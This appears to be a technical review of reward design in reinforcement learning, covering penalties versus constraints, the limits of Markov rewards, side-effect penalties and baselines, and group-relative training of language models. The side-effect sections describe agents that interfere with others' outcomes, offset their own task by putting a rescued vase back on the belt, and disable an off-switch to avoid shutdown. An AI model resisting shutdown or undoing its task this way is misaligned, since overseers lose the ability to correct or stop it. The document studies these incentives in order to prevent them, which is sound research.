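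| | Penalty weight | Multiplier step size |
|---|---|---|
| Values that landed within a point of 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Accuracy at the closest result | 74% | 84% |

The 14 smallest penalty weights left the average at 54% or below, and the other six pushed it to 75% or above. The researchers concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a weight that works. Only the five smallest step sizes failed, because they moved the multiplier too slowly to finish in time. Each constrained run took about 5% longer than a penalized one, but it saves time overall if it replaces several runs. However, the experiment used supervised learning, which is an easier setting than reinforcement learning because the data does not change with the model.

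Step sizes for updating the multipliers vary widely across reinforcement learning studies. Roy and colleagues used 0.03 in the arena, updating every 2,000 steps, and 0.00005 on the large map, updating on every step. They chose the arena's schedule after very frequent updates, based partly on old experience, made the multipliers overshoot in preliminary experiments. Tessler and colleagues used 0.000025 for a simulated Mars rover and 0.0000005 for their robots.

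The limits also changed between environments. On the large map, Roy and colleagues reduced the time allowed in lava from 1% to 0.1% and the required success rate from 99% to 80%. Choosing these limits still takes judgement, but a designer can discuss them with someone who has never trained an agent. Explaining why the penalty should be 2 for a step in lava and 0.1 for a step without looking at the marker is much harder.

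### Multipliers that lag and oscillate

A multiplier responds only after the agent has broken a rule, so it can lag behind the agent's behavior. In Achiam and colleagues' circle task, a four-legged robot trained with an ordinary multiplier stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round of training. Its violations then rose sharply because running required a larger penalty than the multiplier had reached. Starting the multiplier high does not reliably solve the problem, because in simpler tasks a starting value of 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the return.

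Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts immediately. While the agent is over the limit, the penalty weight becomes

λ + α × v / s²

Here v is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, s is the steepness, which measures how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the policy, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. For the agent that was in lava 12% of the time, v = 0.11. With α = 0.3 and s² = 0.1, the correction immediately adds 0.33 to the weight, an increase that took the ordinary multiplier 100 updates. If s² is 1, it adds only 0.033, because a small change in the policy will reduce the cost a lot and a larger correction might overshoot. The correction disappears once the agent is back within the limit, so it does not change which policy solves the problem.

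Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated movement and navigation tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine, while a standard Lagrangian method exceeded it on four, with costs between 25.5 and 30.5. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO also got a higher reward than every other method that stayed within the limit. On the half-cheetah task, however, another method stayed within the limit and got a reward of 2,871, compared with CSPO's 2,008.

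CSPO reintroduces some tuning. The researchers used α = 0.85 for movement tasks and 0.3 for navigation, though they also offer a formula that sets α from the size of the violation. They note that the steepness estimate may be unreliable when costs are rare or change abruptly.

### Rules that allow no exceptions

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average. A character that touches lava once every 100 steps meets the 1% rule, and so does one that spends every hundredth episode entirely in lava. Concentrated violations like the second character's may be tolerable in a game but not in a self-driving car.

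Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to both penalties and Lagrangian methods in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*. Their agent chooses when a car should change lanes, and they remove forbidden actions before it chooses. They also leave those actions out of the calculation of future returns, because filtering only the final choice can leave the agent with a poor option. In their example, the best route is worth 3 but passes through an unsafe state. An agent that learns without the rule heads for that route, finds it blocked and gets 1. An agent that learns with the rule takes a different turning at the start and gets 2. This approach requires a way to determine or predict which actions break the rule.

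A constraint that holds throughout training may still fail in new situations. Ramirez and colleagues accept this but argue that a penalty offers no better protection.

### When ordinary weights are good enough

Some quantities have no natural limit. For example, a designer may want a robot arm to move smoothly without being able to say how much jerk is too much. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences like this and constraints for requirements that must be met, such as a sparsity budget for a neural network. Designers who use fixed penalties on answer length in reasoning models face the same choice between penalties and constraints, which a later section covers.

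Weights can also be easy to set. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* trained over 500 policies. In one of its tasks, a simulated arm with 26 muscles has four seconds to press the button that matches a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for distance from it and, in most versions, a penalty for effort. Bonus weights from 0.5 to 100 all gave a success rate of 100%, except with one of the effort penalties. With a bonus weight of 0.25 or below, the arm usually approached the button without pressing it.

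The choice of terms mattered more than their weights. The success rate stayed below 25% with only the bonus or only the distance penalty, but was close to perfect with both under most effort penalties. Tuning the weight of the distance penalty alone would not have fixed the problem, and once the bonus was added, there would have been little left to tune.

The bonus and the distance penalty both favour moving to the right button, so their exact balance matters little. In the game, however, avoiding lava can conflict with reaching the goal, and the character's rules also set exact frequencies that the balance has to achieve. The reaching study also varied one weight at a time, so it most resembles Roy and colleagues' single-rule sweep, where a wide range of weights worked too.

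## A patrol task that no fixed weights can teach

Roy and colleagues tried 343 combinations of penalty weights without success, but a good one could still lie between the values they tested. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task small enough to show with arithmetic that no fixed weights can teach it.

An agent patrols three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0.

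The best policy therefore spends exactly a third of its time in each place. The agent can do this by tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. It can also repeat the round R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, but then it has to remember how far through the round it is.

### Trying every weight

Suppose each step earns 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. An agent that always makes the same move from a given place ends up in one of four routines. The table compares each routine's average reward per step with that of the coin-tossing patrol.

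| Behaviour | Time in R0, R1, R2 | Average reward | Both weights 0.9 | Both weights 1 | Both weights 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp in R1 | 0, 1, 0 | λ₁ | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Camp in R2 | 0, 0, 1 | λ₂ | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Shuttle between R0 and R1 | ½, ½, 0 | (1 + λ₁)/2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Shuttle between R0 and R2 | ½, 0, ½ | (1 + λ₂)/2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Coin-tossing patrol | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | (1 + λ₁ + λ₂)/3 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |

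If the larger weight is above 1, the agent does best by staying in that region. If both are below 1, it does best by returning to R0 on every other step. That leaves half its time for R1 and R2 together, so at least one of them gets a quarter or less. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward. The patrol is then optimal, but so is every other policy, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

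The patrol is never the single best behaviour because its average reward is a weighted average of the other four routines' rewards. Average reward depends only on how the agent divides its time, and an agent that spent a third of its time on each shuttle and a sixth in each camp would divide its time equally between the three places, just as the patrol does. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only if all the numbers are the same, which here means both weights are 1. The weight-feasibility test would also reject every set of weights if the designer listed the patrol as better than each of the four routines.

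Adding reward terms that depend only on the agent's current place and move would not help. Tossing a coin is optimal only if both moves from each place are equally good, and then any other way of choosing between them is optimal too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trace this to a general difference: a task with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while a task with constraints often doesn't.

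The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an even smaller example, with two scores and one decision. The agent must make the first score as high as possible while keeping the second at 0 or above on average. A quarter of the time, it starts on the right and gains 1 on both scores. Otherwise, it starts on the left and can either stay, which changes neither score, or move right, which adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second.

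| How often it moves from the left | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | −0.5 |
| One time in three | 0.5 | 0 |
| Never | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best policy within the limit moves one time in three. But if the reward is the first score plus λ times the second, a move is worth 1 − λ, so the agent always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when λ is above 1.

A random policy may be hard to defend in practice. The post gives the example of a website that rolls dice to choose what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability. But ruling out randomness would halve the first score in the patrol task. In general, even determining whether any non-random policy meets all the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem.

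### A jump between opposite failures

A designer tuning the patrol's weights would see the agent shuttle when both are 0.99 and camp when both are 1.01. Trying weights between these values would locate the switch more precisely but would not produce a patrol. If behaviour jumps from one failure to the opposite one as a weight passes a threshold, the designer has reason to suspect that the wanted policy is a mixture.

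The jump does not prove that no fixed weights work. The designer may have missed a narrow range of good weights, as Achiam and colleagues may have done with their circling robot. The problem may also lie in the learner if the penalty discourages exploration, as it did with MacGlashan and colleagues' walker.

We can tell these cases apart by finding the weight at which the two failures have equal returns, then calculating the intended behaviour's return at that weight. For example, suppose a game character can stay at home for a reward of 0 or run through lava for 10 steps for a reward of 10. These tie when the penalty is 1 per step in lava. A route that earns 8 with 4 steps in lava returns 4 at that penalty, so it beats both failures and tuning may work. A route that earns 5 with 6 steps in lava returns −1, and no other penalty makes it the best of the three. This test works when the intended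 behaviour involves more lava than one failure and less than the other. In the patrol task, shuttling and camping tie when both weights are 1, and the patrol ties with them.

Algorithms that add a bonus for varied choices can make the jump less abrupt. With both weights at 1, even a tiny bonus makes coin-tossing the only best policy, because the rewards are all equal. This works here because a fair coin happens to produce equal thirds. For other time requirements, the designer would have to balance the bonus against the weights.

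### Multipliers that keep moving after training

The patrol is easy to write as a constrained task that sets a minimum share of time for each of R1 and R2, with one multiplier per constraint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state, so the agent observes their current values as well as its location.

During training, the program samples many combinations of places and multiplier values, and the agent learns the best policy for each pair of multipliers. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can solve it. After training, the policy stays fixed, but the multipliers start at 0 and keep changing while the agent works. At the end of each round of steps, the program applies the usual update to each region's multiplier, adding the step size η times the region's shortfall (its required share of time minus its actual share).

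The table shows a trained agent over three rounds of 10 steps, with η = 0.5. It leaves out the occasional extra step needed to change regions.

| Round | λ₁ | λ₂ | What the agent does | Steps in R0 | Steps in R1 | Steps in R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Shuttles between R0 and R1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.02 | Camps in R2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.68 | Shuttles between R0 and R1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
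| **Total** | | | | **10** | **10** | **10** |

After the third round, the multipliers are back at 0.90 and 0.85 and the cycle repeats. The agent does the wrong thing in every round but divides its time correctly over the whole cycle. When the researchers ran 1,000 rounds with the same round length and η, the agent's policy in R1 also jumped between always leaving and always staying, and on average the agent spent exactly a third of its time there.

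Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multipliers as a memory. While a region's multiplier is above 0, it records how far the agent has fallen behind on that region, and the agent goes there when the shortfall is large enough.

Their theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that the rewards are bounded, and that each round gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run averages. It also applies to an agent that has learned the best policy for each setting of the multipliers, which a neural network may only approximate. Under these assumptions:

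- The agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1.
- Its expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far any single step's reward can be from its required average.

The first guarantee applies to each run. An agent that tossed one coin at the start and then stayed in R1 or R2 forever would spend half its time in each region in expectation, but it would neglect one of them completely in every run. The guarantee rules this out, although the agent can still neglect a region for a while. For the patrol with η = 0.5, the second guarantee allows the time in R0 to fall short of the best possible by a little over a tenth of the total time. A smaller η tightens the bound but makes the multipliers respond more slowly.

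The researchers also trained an agent to patrol four regions of an open square, with 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time required in the respective regions. The agent met these requirements in all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps. This version had no other objective and left half the agent's time free, so it tested only whether the agent could meet the requirements.

### When ordinary multiplier methods fail

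Most multiplier methods, including the one Roy and colleagues used for their game characters, train one policy while the multipliers change and then keep the final policy. On the patrol, that policy might camp or shuttle, depending on when training stopped. The averages recorded during training can meet every requirement even though no single policy does. A designer should therefore save the final policy and measure its behaviour again without updating it.

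An agent that continued training during use would keep the averages right but respond slowly. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary method for 400,000 rounds, the multiplier for R1 passed 1 around round 382,000, but the agent did not start staying in R1 until around round 390,000. It had to relearn to stay there each time, and meanwhile the multiplier overshot. An agent that has already learned a policy for every multiplier value can switch immediately.

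Finding the perfect multipliers doesn't solve the problem either, because every policy scores the same under them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random. Every strategy then has the same expected winnings, so knowing how the opponent plays doesn't help you choose one. But the opponent could exploit any strategy of yours except choosing at random.

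Another option is to store the policies from many rounds and choose actions from their average. For neural networks, this means keeping every copy, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour. None of this is necessary if only one policy is best at the final multipliers, because ordinary methods then approach that policy. Roy and colleagues' characters learned to obey five rules with ordinary multipliers, so it is reasonable to try ordinary multipliers first.

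### What a reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Almost every reward in the earlier sections is Markov. Researchers have studied which tasks such rewards can describe, whatever terms the designer chooses.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the highest return
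- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a similar ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the agent might go through.

For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a task has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in both states, so using the same action everywhere is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The definitions cover only policies without randomness, so they don't cover the coin-tossing patrol, but its reward also could not favour the right combination of choices without favouring the wrong ones.

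Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
3. Use a linear program to choose rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and make them beat the others by the largest possible margin.
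4. If the margin is above 0, return the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

The weight-feasibility test searches only for weights on terms the designer has already chosen, whereas this algorithm can give each state any reward. If the feasibility test fails and the algorithm succeeds, the designer needs new terms. If the algorithm also fails, new terms of the same kind won't help, and the designer needs a constraint, memory or some other change. The algorithm requires a complete model of a finite environment, so it is practical mainly for simplified versions of a task. A reward it finds for one environment may also fail in another, and Abel and colleagues show that there can be no single reward that works in several environments even when the task is expressible in each.

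They ran the algorithm on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some tasks were inexpressible, so the problem is not confined to a few contrived examples.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, that a reward must rank every policy correctly. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the rest matters. When an objective combines several rewards, they prove that a Markov reward can express it only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, such as a minimum that every policy meets, a Markov reward therefore cannot express an objective that maximizes one reward subject to a minimum on another, or one that judges a policy by its lowest score on any of the rewards.

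Their conclusion that almost no such tasks are expressible depends on this strict standard. A designer may not care how a reward ranks two useless policies. Skalse and Abate also note that any policy without memory or randomness is optimal under some Markov reward. The patrol is a stronger example because a reward cannot even single out its best memoryless policy.

They also report that Miura (2022) defined a task as a separation of good policies from bad ones and showed that constraints can express strictly more such tasks than Markov rewards can. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) consider a wider family of goals, which are convex functions of how much time the agent spends in each state and include constrained tasks. They show that a Markov reward that stays the same over time cannot in general describe these goals.

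In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues study what conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, summarize these conditions as the four standard axioms of expected utility theory plus a condition on how preferences extend over time. Those four axioms imply that a lottery between two options cannot be better than both. The patrol task breaks this rule when its limits apply to expected time, because camping in R1 and camping in R2 are each unacceptable, but tossing a coin to choose between them meets both limits.

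Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a function with diminishing returns, such as a square root, to the total. A designer cannot do the same by changing the reward on each step. Rewards of 9 and 16 add up to 25, whose square root is 5, but their separate square roots add up to 7. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories identically can differ only in the scale and starting point of their returns. Therefore, no choice of step rewards can reproduce the square root of the total in every environment, although one may in a particular environment.

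### Adding memory

The usual reply is that a reward function can express these tasks once the state includes enough of the past. If the state includes the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating it expresses "always move in the same direction". If the patrolling agent can see how far it is through the six-step round, it can earn 1 for each correct move.

The simplest memory is a complete record of the past, but Abel and colleagues warn that learning becomes harder as the history grows. With two choices per step, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. A reward machine is a small program that stores much less. It tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached and gives rewards accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, and extends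 them to rewards that vary randomly.

Reward machines also have drawbacks. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that standard ones are unsuitable for tasks that involve counting, and proposes a more expressive kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that most approaches also need a labelling function to translate the raw state into events such as "entered R1". To build a machine for the six-step round, the designer would also have to work out the schedule in advance. The moving multipliers need only the required shares, and they summarize the past in one number per rule.

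Abel and Ho describe stock augmentation, a related 2025 method by Ávila Pires and colleagues that can express goals such as keeping a return within a given range. They say Markov rewards remain the default despite their limits because they suit standard planning and learning algorithms, which break a long task into single steps.

Memory does not solve the last class of tasks that Skalse and Abate study, which they call modal. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether an agent has obeyed depends on what it could have done, which its history may not reveal. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express the instruction by penalizing every state from which the agent cannot return to the start. But the designer would have to identify all those states in advance, and the list could be wrong in another environment.

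## The choice of baseline in side-effect penalties

An agent that can always return to its start state has done nothing irreversible, but most designers want something less strict. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, yet the robot's designer may never think of writing a reward term for vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings. On every step, the agent receives

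r − β × d(s, b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and β is the penalty weight.

A side-effect penalty measures an agent's impact against a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this baseline from a reference value for judging how well an agent performs. This baseline also differs from those in language model training, which only reduce noise in learning.

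Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. A constraint against making the start state unreachable would forbid an agent from making an omelette, however large the reward.

### Measuring the deviation

The simplest measure is unreachability, which is 1 if the agent can no longer return to the baseline state. This gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

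Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. Two vases have four possible states, and the agent can reach all four when both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, which gives a deviation of 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, which gives 0.75. The discounted version also counts a state as partly lost if it takes longer to reach.

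*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility, which is based on goals instead of states. It measures how much the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed, and it usually counts gains as well as losses.

### The sushi belt

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt.

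Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for this loss even though the person caused it. The agent can avoid the penalty by removing the sushi before the person can eat it, which is called interference. Agents trained with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty interfered when the baseline was the starting state, and scored 0 on a task metric where 1 was ideal.

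Both routes take equally long, so even a small penalty determines which one the agent takes. If interfering took extra time, a small enough β might make the agent leave the sushi alone, but it would also weaken the penalty for damage the agent itself caused.

### The vase that goes back on the belt

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer receives a penalty when that happens.

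In the second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every remaining step. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

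To see why no β fixes this, suppose the deviation is 0.2 on every step after the rescue while the vase is intact. There are 16 steps left, and a vase that goes back on the belt breaks after 4 of them. Without discounting, the returns are:

| β | Save the vase and leave it | Save it, then put it back | Never touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 18 | 42 | 0 |
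| 100 | −270 | −30 | 0 |

Leaving the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 3.2β, while putting it back incurs only 0.8β, so the agent does better by putting it back for every positive β. When β is above 62.5, the agent does best by never touching the vase, which still breaks. When β is 0, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, but it also has no penalty for any other damage. A larger rescue reward doesn't stop the agent from putting the vase back, because the agent collects the reward before deciding whether to do so.

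Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each penalty. With discounted relative reachability, the agent scored 0 even at the best value. The arithmetic also rules out the values in between, unlike in the game character's failed sweep.

The argument assumes that saving the vase counts as a deviation, but undiscounted relative reachability, which counts only losses of reachability, gives a saved vase a deviation of 0. The agent could still put the vase back and reach every state reachable from the baseline. Agents using this measure passed the test, but the measure ignores every reversible change, however inconvenient.

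### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Turner and colleagues changed the baseline instead. Their stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. On the next step, the vase is off the belt whether the agent acts or not, so leaving it there brings no further penalty.

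In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would also result in a broken vase. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state. The vase breaks in only one simulation, so the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two simulations at every future step, giving more distant steps less weight.

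They tested every combination of baseline and measure in the two belt environments and a third in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The table lists the environments that each combination failed.

| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
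|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Box | Sushi | Sushi |
| Inaction | Box, and vase if discounted | Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Vase (mixed results if counting only losses) |
| Stepwise inaction | Box | None | None |

Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline because both routes make the starting state unreachable and so incur the full penalty. It passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline because there too the starting state becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty cannot affect its choice.

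### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built the stepwise baseline into a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could earn on each one after taking action a. Its training reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where λ plays the role of β. Nobody tells the agent what counts as damage. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, so Turner and colleagues reasoned that preserving the ability to pursue many goals would usually preserve the one the designer forgot to specify. They used 30 random rewards by default, but five were enough.

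Versions of the method were tested in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid a different behavior in each: trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full method | None |
| Starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | Vase |
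| Counting only losses | Off-switch |
| No rollouts | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, counting only losses) | Off-switch, vase |

The off-switch test shows why the method penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. Avoiding shutdown produces a gain, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

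Rollouts matter here because shutdown comes a step after the agent's choice. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch is worth 250, and doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. A one-step comparison therefore gives a difference of 1, while a comparison with shutdown gives 250.

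With the stepwise baseline, λ has a usable range. The agent traps the crate if λ is too small and never finishes the task if λ exceeds 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to 0, which makes the fraction in the formula 1. The reward for the final step is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative for λ > 1.

### The open door

The stepwise baseline fails to handle a different kind of delayed effect, even with rollouts. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase.

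The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then. From that point on, doing nothing would result in a broken vase. Closing the door does not remove the earlier penalty, and it takes an extra step. Increasing β adds the same amount to the penalty for both plans, so it cannot make closing the door worthwhile.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example. After a car accelerates, doing nothing would carry it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for the accident when it accelerates and would probably incur another for braking, since braking departs from the default. A larger β could therefore make braking less attractive.

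The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, including useful offsetting such as closing the door, which was opened only as a means to an end. Putting the vase back on the belt is harmful because it undoes the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to distinguish the two cases. In the belt example, the agent would earn 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 for the rescue. With a deviation of 0.2, each such step is worth 1 − 0.2β. Tuning β can therefore solve the problem under the new form of task reward, because the agent keeps the vase safe for any β below 5.

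Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard offsetting as unsolved. They raise three objections to preventing it by continuing to reward the agent after it finishes the task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no distinct moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

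Vika also suggests a hybrid that leaves the task reward unchanged and restarts the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, doing nothing would leave the vase off the belt, so putting it back counts as a deviation from the baseline. This works only if task rewards are rare and include no shaping, since a bonus for each step of progress would keep resetting the baseline. The post does not test the hybrid.

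### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but at almost any point on a winding road it would make a car crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driving agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of following the road would fix this, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

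Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should be a safe policy. In the earlier 2020 paper on future tasks, the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. It is meant to keep the agent from being penalized for harm it did not cause. This approach makes sense if the default is an agent that never started work. It is less convincing for the stepwise baseline in a moving car, where the agent's own driving created the danger. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy as the default.

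A good baseline also cannot make up for a bad deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste, with a switched-off plant as the baseline. Because the penalty counts only mass, the controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A high penalty weight makes the controller shut down the plant, and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste, so the measure has to distinguish between the two kinds of waste.

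### Tests in larger environments

The gridworld results show which incentives a penalty creates, but exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than these. The method in the 2020 paper on future tasks rewards an agent for remaining able to reach randomly chosen states, counting only those it could also have reached if it had done nothing since the start. A neural-network version interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without this inaction baseline and 0.05 times with it. In a box-pushing puzzle with three boxes, the network version caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the future-task reward. None of these environments gave the agent a reason to offset, so the experiments did not test the inaction baseline's main weakness.

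*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Its side effects are disturbances to green cells, which do not affect the reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the stepwise penalty there with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the penalised agents with agents trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but no penalty.

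| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The researchers also tried penalizing the number of cells that differed from the starting state. In the second and third tasks, where little changed unless the agent acted, this penalty reduced side effects more than their own method did, but the agent earned less reward. In the last task, where cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. This result is consistent with the problem with starting-state baselines, although the penalty also used a different deviation measure.

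Turner and colleagues evaluated these agents on their training levels. In a separate sweep on the first task, the method still reduced side effects when every episode used a new level. The weight λ had to be chosen carefully, because a final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious than the default of 0.1, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

Recent work keeps the comparison with inaction and changes other parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful changes, so it loses the protection that penalizing gains provided in the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and automatically adjusts the weight λ while the system is in use, with a guarantee on the long-run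 rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer still has to choose a baseline action.

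## Normalised and saturated rewards in language model training

Changing the baseline in a side-effect penalty can change which behaviour is best. In language model training, however, subtracting a baseline usually leaves the goal unchanged and only makes learning steadier. The next step can change the goal, because the training program may divide the result by a normalising factor or pass the reward through a curve that levels off. Designers can easily overlook this step, but it can completely remove the effect of a weight they are tuning.

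### Group-relative training

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. A typical reward is 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 otherwise.

Training also needs an advantage, a measure of how much better an answer did than expected. PPO usually trains a second network to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets it from other answers to the same prompt:

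1. Sample a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. Give each answer a reward R.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage A.
4. Make every token of the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to A divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

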